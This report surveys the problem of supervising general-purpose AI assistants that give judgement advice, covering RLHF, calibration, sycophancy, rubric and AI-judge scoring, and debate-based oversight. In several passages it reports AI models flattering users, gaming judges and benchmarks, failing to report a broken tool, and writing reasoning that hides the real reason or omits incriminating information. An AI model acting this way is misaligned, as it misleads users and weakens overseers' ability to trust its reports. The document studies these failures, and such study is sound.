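# General-purpose AI assistants that give judgement across many fields: technical requirements, human oversight and user trust

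## What a general assistant that gives judgement is, and why it is hard to supervise

A general-purpose AI assistant is a program that people consult in ordinary language about almost anything, from a rash to a lease to a quarrel at work. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Such an assistant is built on a large language model, a neural network that learns from a very large body of text how to continue a passage, and that developers then train further to answer questions. Many of the questions people ask have answers they could look up. Others have no agreed answer, because a good reply has to weigh evidence and the person's circumstances and values. Answering such a question is a judgement task, and it is hard to say who could tell whether the assistant did it well.

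A warehouse shift manager might ask an assistant whether to leave her job. She has a heart condition that night work makes worse, a mortgage, and an employment contract with a three-month notice period and a clause that bars her from working for a competitor for a year. A cardiologist could check what the assistant wrote about her condition, an employment lawyer could check what it wrote about the clause, and a mortgage adviser could check its calculations, but none of them could grade the whole answer alone. The recommendation may be bad even if each part is accurate. For example, the assistant might explain the contract correctly but overlook that resigning would end the sick pay she is likely to need. It is also partly up to her how much risk to her heart to accept in order to keep her house secure.

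She will find out months later how the decision turned out, and only for the option she chose. If she resigns and has a better job by spring, the advice may have been good or she may have been lucky.

Questions like hers are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of those, or 6%, people were asking what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness made up 27% of this group, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. The study counted each conversation only under its most prominent topic, so the shift manager's question would probably count as a career question, and its medical and legal sides would not be counted. Some users said they had turned to Claude because they could not reach or afford a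 professional. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or how people acted on the guidance.

### How far such assistants exist in December 2026

OpenAI reported more than a billion active users at the end of July (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users by December, up from more than 900 million in February (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026).

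Some assistants now also act for their users. On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that it says "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas" (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI launched a rival, Dots, later that month for subscribers who pay $100 a month, and in early December opened it to those who pay $20. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. Parvez (2026) points out in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* that both agents can reach a person's emails, logins and calendar.

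This makes a mistake more serious for the shift manager, because an agent with access to her mailbox could draft her resignation and, if she allowed it, send it. The agent's maker may also have a stake in some of its users' choices. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. OpenAI tracks how well its agents perform with an evaluation called LifeVal, and Forlini's examples from it are errands such as finding and booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. It is harder to check whether someone should resign than whether their groceries came, so good scores on errands are weak evidence that an agent would advise the shift manager well.

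The best evidence on what people hand over to AI assistants comes from a pilot described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026). A Stanford lab, an Oxford lab and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used Anthropic's usage data to study their own questions. Each group had its own sample of about 250,000 conversations, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). No outsider read the conversations. Claude answered the researchers' questions about each one, and the researchers received only descriptions of groups of conversations, with totals.

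The figures on stakes come only from the Stanford group. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had the model sort conversations into four tiers according to how hard the task would be to undo, who would see the result and how much damage an error could do. Among conversations with a task to classify, 20% were ephemeral (private and fully reversible), 24% operational, 44% consequential and 12% high-stakes. The shift manager's question involves legal and financial guidance, which ranked highest with a mean tier of 2.14 on a scale from 0 to 3, as well as career support (1.70) and personal health and lifestyle guidance (1.19).

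Anthropic says, a little loosely, that people delegate consequential tasks in over half of Claude conversations. Shao and colleagues found no actionable task in 34% of conversations, and the 56% in the top two tiers is a share of the remainder, or about 37% of the whole sample. The classification is also uncertain. For each question, the Stanford team compared the model's labels with their own on ten conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, and at first got 56% agreement. They then reworded the instructions until the model matched them on all ten, which is little evidence that the wording works on other conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions that had worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. The sample also covers only two weeks of consumer chat, without business customers or agents. It seems safe to conclude that people bring a good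 deal of consequential work to the assistant, but not to rely on the exact percentage.

People check the assistant's output up to a point. In 72% of conversations, the person led and the AI assisted. Conversations grew from 6.5 turns on ephemeral tasks to 12.4 on high-stakes ones, and the share of users who took the output word for word fell from 21% to 13%. But the share who substantially reworked it peaked at 60% on consequential tasks and dropped to 52% on high-stakes ones, where more people asked for explanations instead. Shao and colleagues interpret this shift in two ways. In their results, they describe it as closer scrutiny before relying on the output; in their conclusion, they say it may be a weakening of human oversight where it matters most. We can't tell from the totals which interpretation is right, because a person who asks for an explanation may be testing the answer or just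 getting comfortable with it.

### How ratings shape the assistant

Nobody can write down rules that pick out a good answer to the shift manager. Developers therefore train assistants on people's preferences between answers. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it runs in four steps:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same question.
2. A human rater reads them and marks which one is better.
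3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict such ratings. It takes in a question and an answer and returns a single number, the score.
4. The assistant writes a great many fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the assistant towards the kind of answer that scores well.

The usual reward model in step 3 estimates the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r(A) and r(B) are the answers' scores and σ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a 2-point lead for A gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. Step 4 then maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because otherwise training tends to produce strange text that scores well.

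The score in these formulas estimates what raters approve of, not whether an answer is true or good for the user, so the method works to the extent that raters approve of the better answer. Suppose one answer advises the shift manager to ask for day shifts on medical grounds before she resigns and explains in some detail why the order matters, while another warmly supports her in leaving. A rater with ten minutes and no knowledge of employment law may well prefer the warm one. If such mistakes were random, most would cancel out over thousands of comparisons. But when they lean in one direction, the reward model learns them as part of the standard and applies them to every answer it scores.

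Some evidence suggests that users can approve of this kind of conversation even when it does not benefit them. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found rare cases in which the exchange undermined the user's ability to decide. According to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, the people affected at first rated those conversations positively. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the harm. Sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, is the milder and more familiar form. In one of Anthropic's examples, which is close to the shift manager's case, an assistant agrees that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call".

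Human raters are also slow and expensive, so developers have handed part of the work to AI. To improve Claude's advice on relationships, Anthropic had Claude write two responses to each invented scenario and had a separate copy of Claude grade them against the company's constitution, a written account of how Claude should behave. This solves the shortage of rater time but leaves open who checks the grader. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues warn that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that people may struggle to understand and verify the resulting system of oversight.

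### A task with a checker

Some very hard questions have answers that people can check, so difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain why a general assistant is hard to supervise. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read and check by hand. But it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before it. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician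 outside Anthropic, also confirmed the result by computer, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean does not check whether the theorem is the one people had in mind, so somebody still has to read its statement, which is short. Confidence in the result depends on that statement and on a checking program that many people have examined.

Such a checker also helps with training. The model attempts a proof and the program accepts or rejects it, so no rater has to judge it. The model can then become much more capable than the people who train it, and they can still tell whether it has succeeded.

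Software can redo the shift manager's mortgage payments, and anyone can look up the notice period in her contract, but no program can mark the recommendation she was given "accepted" or "rejected". Medicine lies partly in between, because a later test can confirm or refute a diagnosis but can't settle whether a job is worth the strain on her heart. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, observe that earlier research on overreliance on technology mostly concerned fields with clear standards of correctness. They argue that overreliance is harder to detect, and may matter more, when people defer to a language model on life choices or ethical questions.

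### Supervising the assistant and trusting an answer

Without a checker, the developer still has to supervise the assistant, and the shift manager still has to decide what to do with one answer.

Developers call the person or system that evaluates an AI's outputs, in training or in use, the overseer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) gave the problem its name, scalable oversight, and used an office-cleaning robot as an example. The owner wants an office that would still please them after hours of careful inspection, but nobody can inspect for hours after every attempt, so training has to rely on signs that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. In that example, the overseer lacks time. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) emphasizes ability, since the AI may be better than its overseer at most of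 the skills the task needs. Scalable oversight now usually means methods for supervising AI systems that may outperform their overseers on the task at hand. Time and ability are both limited in the case of the shift manager's question. No developer can convene a doctor, a lawyer and a mortgage adviser for every such conversation, and the panel might still miss something the assistant caught, or mark it as a mistake.

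Research on users' trust is older and began with autopilots and factory control rooms. Lee and See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as following the advice or leaving the task to the machine. People often trust a system without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. The shift manager may doubt the assistant but follow its advice because she cannot afford a lawyer, or she may trust the advice but be too afraid to act on it. Surveys of how much people trust AI are therefore a limited guide to what they do with its answers.

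In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, relying on automation when one should not, from disuse, neglecting it when it would have helped. For an assistant, over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, so a user needs more than a general opinion of the product. Suppose the assistant gives sound advice 95 times in 100. A user who always follows it will go wrong five times without knowing which five, while a user who verifies everything loses much of the assistant's usefulness. To do better than either, a user needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones, such as stated confidence that matches how often the assistant is right.

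Success on one side does not guarantee success on the other, but the failures are connected. Mistakes that survive training are disproportionately ones that raters missed, usually because the answer read well. The shift manager will also find such a mistake hard to notice, because she has less time than a rater and more reason to hope for a particular answer. If she gives the answer a thumbs-up and the developer trains on her rating, the next version of the assistant will be slightly more likely to repeat the mistake.

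## What the assistant would need technically

To advise the shift manager well, an assistant would have to combine knowledge from several fields, be confident only when it has reason to be, find out what it needs to know about her life, and tell her things she may not want to hear. Its developer would need some way to score its answers in training. It would also help if the assistant could notice errors in its own reasoning. Developers have made uneven progress on these six requirements, partly because some are much harder to measure than others.

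### Knowing several fields and combining them

An assistant's breadth comes mostly from its training text, which covers heart disease, employment law, mortgages and nearly everything else people write about. Developers then train it further on professional tasks and connect it to tools such as a calculator and web search, which lets it look up this year's sick-pay rules instead of relying on an old version from its training text.

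The best-known test of professional work is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026), which draws tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy and has experts compare the AI's work with a human professional's. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the same tasks but compares models only with each other, so its Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, don't measure how models compare with human professionals. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rating at 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856). The margins of error are about 26 points either way, so there is no clear leader. The reference model is rated 1600, and on the usual Elo scale Claude's 266-point lead over it means winning about 82 comparisons in 100.

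AI does much worse on whole projects. In the Remote Labor Index, AI agents attempt projects that freelancers have already completed for pay, and human evaluators decide whether the AI's work is at least as good. Claude Fable 5 reaches that standard on 15.8% of projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. Many of the projects involve design, video or 3D models, so the figure is a poor guide to how well AI would advise someone about a lease or an illness. But even these projects come with a clear brief. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both benchmarks and a third, and concluded that the tasks are too well-defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole professions. The shift manager has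 no such brief, so the assistant would also have to work out what the question is.

In health, the main test is OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations, each with a checklist written by physicians for grading the reply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 58.3 out of 100 on it, and 36.6 on its hardest questions. On HealthBench Professional, a newer test that covers clinicians' own uses, it scored 64.7, up from 51.8 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI thinks the strongest models are close to a "noise ceiling" on the original test, beyond which differences in score mean little. If so, part of the roughly 40 points GPT-6 Astra missed probably reflects disagreement over what a good reply contains rather than bad medicine.

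In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians rated replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above replies written by other physicians on every criterion. The physicians who wrote replies had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. The panel reviewed 3,500 responses to representative health conversations. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the panel judged only the written replies, not what patients did with them. The study is still good evidence that a lack of ordinary medical knowledge is no longer the main limitation of these assistants.

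Models do less well when the work involves long records and files. The top score is 58 out of 100 on Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index*, which combines medical knowledge with tasks such as reading fragmented patient records. The best model scores 38.3% on a test of reasoning inside professional spreadsheets that was published with Surge AI's *DAYJOB*.

None of these tests contains a problem like the shift manager's. GDPval sorts its tasks by occupation and HealthBench covers only health, so an assistant could do well on both and still overlook her sick pay. A test of such questions would need graders who can judge answers that span several fields.

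### Being confident only when it is likely to be right

An assistant is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Developers can get a confidence figure by asking the model to state one, by using the probabilities it assigns to its words, or by asking it the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree.

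Two measures are standard. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of answers, pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and oᵢ is 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better, and an assistant that always says 50% gets 0.25. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers of similar confidence into bins and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving each bin b a weight equal to its share of the answers:

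ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers fall in a bin where the average confidence is 90%, but only 70% of them are right. That bin adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the total.

An assistant can have a perfect ECE even if its confidence figures don't help users find its mistakes. If the assistant that gives sound advice 95 times in 100 attached 95% confidence to every answer, its ECE would be zero, but users could not tell which five answers were likely to be bad. If it instead attached 100% confidence to 80 answers, all of them right, and 75% to the other 20, of which 15 were right, its ECE would still be zero, but users would have only 20 answers to check. The Brier score would improve only from 0.0475 to 0.0375.

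In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a two-part explanation of why models so often make unfounded claims. They asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The first part of the explanation concerns the initial training on text. A model that produced only true statements could also be used to sort true statements from false ones, by checking which ones it assigns a high probability. The model will therefore produce errors where nobody could learn to do the sorting because the facts follow no pattern. Under the explanation's assumptions, the error rate in generated text is at least about twice the error rate in sorting, minus terms that are small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. Birthdays are an example, since each person has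 one right date and 364 wrong ones. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model with only this initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The finished product can avoid these errors, since a model can learn to say "I don't know".

The second part explains why models don't learn this well enough. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a 60% chance of being right therefore scores 0.6 points on average if it guesses and 0 if it abstains, and guessing is still the better choice when the chance is only 5%. A developer who wants to rank high on leaderboards will end up with a model that guesses, much as a student does in a multiple-choice exam with no penalty for mistakes.

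Kalai and colleagues propose changing the marking. The question would state a confidence threshold t, a right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1−t) points. With t at 0.75 the cost is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The model with a 60% chance of being right now expects

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

from guessing, so it does better to abstain. In general, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above t. A threshold of 0.5 makes a mistake cost 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 makes it cost 9. They want the field to mark its existing leading benchmarks this way, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh the many that reward guessing.

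Some evaluators have partly addressed this problem. In a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, work that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination now receives no credit. But a model would also get zero for declining the task, so by the reasoning above it should still attempt the task when unsure.

Human ratings add to the problem because, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. The shift manager's assistant could therefore learn from those ratings to sound sure about the non-compete clause even when courts disagree about such clauses.

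Recent models make fewer mistakes of this kind. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, and it made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the search tool the model needed was not working, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to report this ten times as often as Astra. Fewer errors don't show that a model is calibrated, because it can be right more often and still express just as much confidence when it is wrong.

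All these measures also require someone to know the right answer. Even for short factual questions, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that automatic marking can reject a valid answer because its wording is not on the accepted list. No such list exists for "should I resign?" A bare "I don't know" would not help the shift manager much either. It would be more useful to tell her that her notice period is certain, that a court might or might not enforce the clause, and that how much risk to accept is her decision. Researchers can check the first two statements.

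### Finding out about the user's situation

The shift manager may not mention her sick pay, or even her heart, when she asks her question.

A doctor or lawyer would draw these facts out of her. The best evidence on whether assistants do so comes from a randomized trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). In the trial, 1,298 people in the UK were given medical scenarios to act out at home, such as a student's sudden, very severe headache. They had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Some participants consulted one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used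 whatever they normally would, mostly internet search.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

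In the transcripts, information was lost at two points. First, users left things out, which largely explains why GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when given the whole scenario but only 65.7% of the time in conversation. Of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 opened with only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Second, users had trouble picking out the good suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The conditions users finally listed were correct 38.7% of the time, little better than if they had chosen at random. For all three models, more was lost at the second step than at the first.

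Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also tried two kinds of test without real users, exam questions and simulated patients, and neither revealed the problem. In several cases a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions, while its users scored below 20% on the scenarios. The simulated patients, played by a second model, named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results on a given scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

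The trial ran in the autumn of 2024, and today's models are far better. The participants were also acting out someone else's illness, and might have described their own more fully. The gap is therefore probably a different size for assistants in late 2026. Its cause may well remain, though, because even a more knowledgeable model depends on what its user tells it.

One remedy is for the assistant to ask for missing context. This is hard to train because a rater who compares two single replies may prefer a complete answer over a clarifying question, whose benefit only appears a turn or two later. OpenAI has physicians assess whether replies seek missing context, and reports that GPT-5.5 Instant failed to do so less often than older models or the physicians themselves. Asking does not address the second loss in Bean's trial, which came after the model had made the right suggestion. An assistant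 that stated one main recommendation and checked that the person had understood it might help more there than a better diagnosis.

The other remedy is memory. A language model retains nothing between conversations, so the product saves notes about the user, or past conversations, and gives the model the relevant ones with a new question. An agent that can read the shift manager's email might find her contract without asking her for it. Tests of long documents, such as one that Artificial Analysis runs on medical records, show whether a model can use the information it is given, but not whether it can detect that something is missing or that last year's note about the manager's mortgage is out of date.

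### Telling people what they don't want to hear

If the shift manager has already made up her mind and wants the assistant to agree, training on approval ratings pushes it to do so. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed a set of human preference data and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People and reward models also sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

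In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse poor decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in standard tests and in trials with small groups of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the test and trial results. It also said that ChatGPT's memory could sometimes make the sycophancy worse.

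Later experiments suggest that sycophancy harms users even though they like it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict from their lives, those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

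Training an assistant to sound friendly may be enough to make it less reliable. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, trained five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they were more likely to confirm a user's false belief, especially if the user sounded sad. This is a concern when a tired shift manager asks for advice at two in the morning.

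Developers now test for sycophancy and train against it. OpenAI listed reducing it among the main improvements in GPT-5. A common test puts the same question to a model with and without the user's opinion and counts how often the answer changes. Any change is a fault if the question is factual, but judgement tasks are less clear, because the shift manager's eagerness to leave is also evidence of what she values that a good adviser would consider. A fairer test might keep her values fixed and change only who is asking. If the assistant tells the manager to resign but tells her worried sister, who describes the same facts and wishes, that the manager should stay, one of them has received bad advice.

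### Scoring answers that have no key

All of this training requires a way to score the model's output. For judgement tasks, developers mainly use rubrics, AI judges and written constitutions in place of an answer key, often combining them.

A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached. HealthBench works this way. Physicians write criteria for each conversation, some with negative points for harmful content, and a model checks which ones a reply meets. The score is the total earned divided by the maximum possible. A rubric for the shift manager's question might look like this:

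| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests asking for day shifts before resigning | +8 | Yes |
| Warns that resigning would end sick pay | +7 | No |
| Gives the notice period correctly | +5 | Yes |
| States that the non-compete clause is certainly void | −6 | Yes |

This answer earns 8 + 5 − 6 = 7 out of a possible 20, or 35%. The calculation is transparent, and an expert can dispute any line of it. But if the person who wrote the rubric had forgotten about sick pay, an answer that left it out would lose no points, and training would never correct the omission.

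Rubrics also favour longer answers, which have more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI corrects for this known weakness on HealthBench Professional by deducting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's replies averaged 3,185 characters, so it lost about 3.5 points, falling from 68.2 to 64.7. GPT-5.5 wrote longer replies and lost 5.4 points.

Good rubrics are also expensive. OpenAI draws on more than 260 physicians, who have reviewed over 700,000 example replies, but no comparable profession covers questions like the shift manager's.

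A cheaper option is an AI judge. The developer shows a model a question and two answers, usually in both orders, and asks which is better. An answer's score is the share of comparisons it wins. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier work in which strong AI judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. The same work found that judges favour answers in a particular position, longer answers and answers they wrote themselves. Swapping the order deals with the position bias, but the other two are harder to remove. Agreement with people is also limited evidence that a judge is good, since people can prefer sycophantic answers. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a bad answer does more harm than rejecting a good one, because it reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward.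 A model trained against a judge for long enough may also learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, which is known as judge hacking.

A constitution gives the judge written principles to apply. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Constitutional AI*. First the model answers a request, criticizes its answer against a principle and rewrites it, and the developers train it on the rewritten answers. Then the model compares pairs of answers against a principle. If it gives answer A an 80% probability of being better, the developers train the reward model to predict that A wins with 80% probability, and training continues as in RLHF. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, and trains its models on many examples of how the principles apply, to develop "judgment that generalizes to new situations". It is an open question whether this kind of training does generalize.

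Principles make the developer's standards public, so people can object to them. But principles don't settle hard cases. "Respect her autonomy" and "protect her health" both apply to the shift manager and may conflict, and then the score depends on how the grading model weighs them. If that model is a copy of the one being trained, it's likely to miss the same things.

### Knowing the limits of its own reasoning

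Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Imagining and building wise machines* that many of these problems stem from a single missing ability, metacognition, which is the ability to monitor and adjust one's own thinking. Their starting point is that wisdom helps people with problems that no calculation can solve, for instance because the values at stake have no common scale, the decision will change what the person wants, or nobody can list the possible outcomes. The shift manager's choice between her heart and her house arguably has all three features.

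In their account, people approach such problems with simple strategies, such as rules of thumb and stories about how things might go. These strategies often conflict, so a wise person also needs a second level of strategies to manage them. The second level is used to get the information a simple strategy needs, choose between conflicting ones, and check the result before acting on it. In one example, a world-class cardiologist consults a much more junior colleague who knows the patient's history better. The cardiologist has noticed a gap in her knowledge, looked for someone who could fill it, and decided whose view should prevail.

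Johnson and colleagues expect an AI with these abilities to be more reliable in unfamiliar situations, better at explaining itself, easier to cooperate with and safer. In the failures described above, an assistant that monitored its inputs would have asked Bean's participants about the symptoms they left out, and one that checked its results might have caught the advice to lie down in a dark room.

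It is still a sketch, and the available tests cover only parts of it. In the most encouraging tests, which concern factual questions, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that large models could predict fairly well which questions they would answer correctly, but were less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of task (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*). Models therefore have some self-knowledge to build on, but it is weakest in the new situations where Johnson and colleagues would most want it.

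Models have done less well in tests of self-explanation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and examined cases where the hint changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Those models are old now, but the problem remains. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. An assistant's explanation of why it recommended resigning may therefore be plausible without giving the actual reason.

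The proposal also requires a way to tell whether an assistant was right to trust its own judgement or defer to a specialist, and developers lack one for judgement tasks. They could instead reward visible signs of wisdom, such as admitting uncertainty or mentioning other points of view, but a model could learn to produce these signs without doing the monitoring they are supposed to reflect.

### Which requirements developers can measure

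Developers can measure part of each requirement with facts, records or consistency checks. The rest needs a trusted judge, meaning an overseer whose verdict on the whole answer we would have good reason to accept. Doctors could play that role in Bean's trial because the scenarios were ordinary medical cases and the doctors agreed, but it isn't clear that anyone could play it for the shift manager's question.

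| Requirement | Measurable without a trusted judge | Needs a trusted judge |
|---|---|---|
| Competence across fields | Facts, calculations and tasks with an answer key | Whether the parts add up to good advice |
| Calibration and abstention | Confidence in claims that records or later events settle | Confidence in a recommendation |
| Finding out about the user | How much of a known scenario reaches the assistant, and how much of its advice reaches the user | Which missing facts mattered most in a real case |
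| Resistance to sycophancy | Whether the answer changes with the user's opinion or with who is asking | Whether it ought to have changed |
| Training signal | Whether scores depend on length, order or authorship | Whether a higher score means a better answer |
| Knowing its own limits | Whether the model predicts its own factual errors | Whether it noticed the consideration that should have decided the matter |

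The consistency checks in the middle column are more useful than they may seem, because inconsistent answers prove that something is wrong even when nobody knows the right answer. But an assistant that gave everyone the same bad advice in the same measured tone would pass them all.

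## Three views on whether supervision and trust can keep up

No test can replace a trusted judge for the shift manager's question, so the developer has to keep getting trustworthy judgement as the assistant improves. Researchers disagree about how. Some think people can go on judging AI's work if other AI systems help them (assisted judgement). Others think people can leave much of the work unjudged, because a model that learns from the work people can judge well will also do well on the rest (generalization). A third group, many of whom study automation and human–computer interaction, think people get worse at overseeing AI as they hand more work to it, unless developers limit what the AI does or redesign it around the overseer (weakening oversight).

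### People can remain the judges if AI helps them

The case for assisted judgement has four premises:

1. People can evaluate many answers that they could not have produced themselves.
2. An AI that defends a false answer has to defend a weak point somewhere, and an equally capable opponent can expose it.
3. People and AI systems make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's.
4. Developers can build up the help in stages, starting with helpers whose work people can judge unaided.

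If all four hold, people can supervise an assistant that knows far more than they do.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, assume that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it. They compare this to a problem in computer science, where it can be very hard to find a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once, but quick to check a proposed one. Most computer scientists believe that this gap between finding and checking is real, although nobody has proved it. Leike and colleagues concede that their assumption fails for some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions, but argue that it holds again if the user also wants an explanation, which is usually easier to evaluate than to write. For example, the shift manager could evaluate an argument that quotes her contract more easily than a bare "yes, resign".

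She might still miss a flaw in that argument, but an opponent could point it out. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose having two AI systems argue opposing sides before a weaker judge. Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose one system tells the shift manager that she would lose only her wages by resigning. The other replies that she would also lose her sick pay, and quotes the rule. The first system must now deny that the rule exists or say that it doesn't apply to her, and either claim is narrower and easier to check than the original advice. The dishonest system has to defend every point successfully, because the honest one needs to refute only one.

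The help can also be cooperative. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that if people and models make different mistakes, a system that combines their judgements could oversee AI better than either alone. For example, the shift manager's sister might not know the law on non-compete clauses, but may know that the manager always says she is fine when she isn't.

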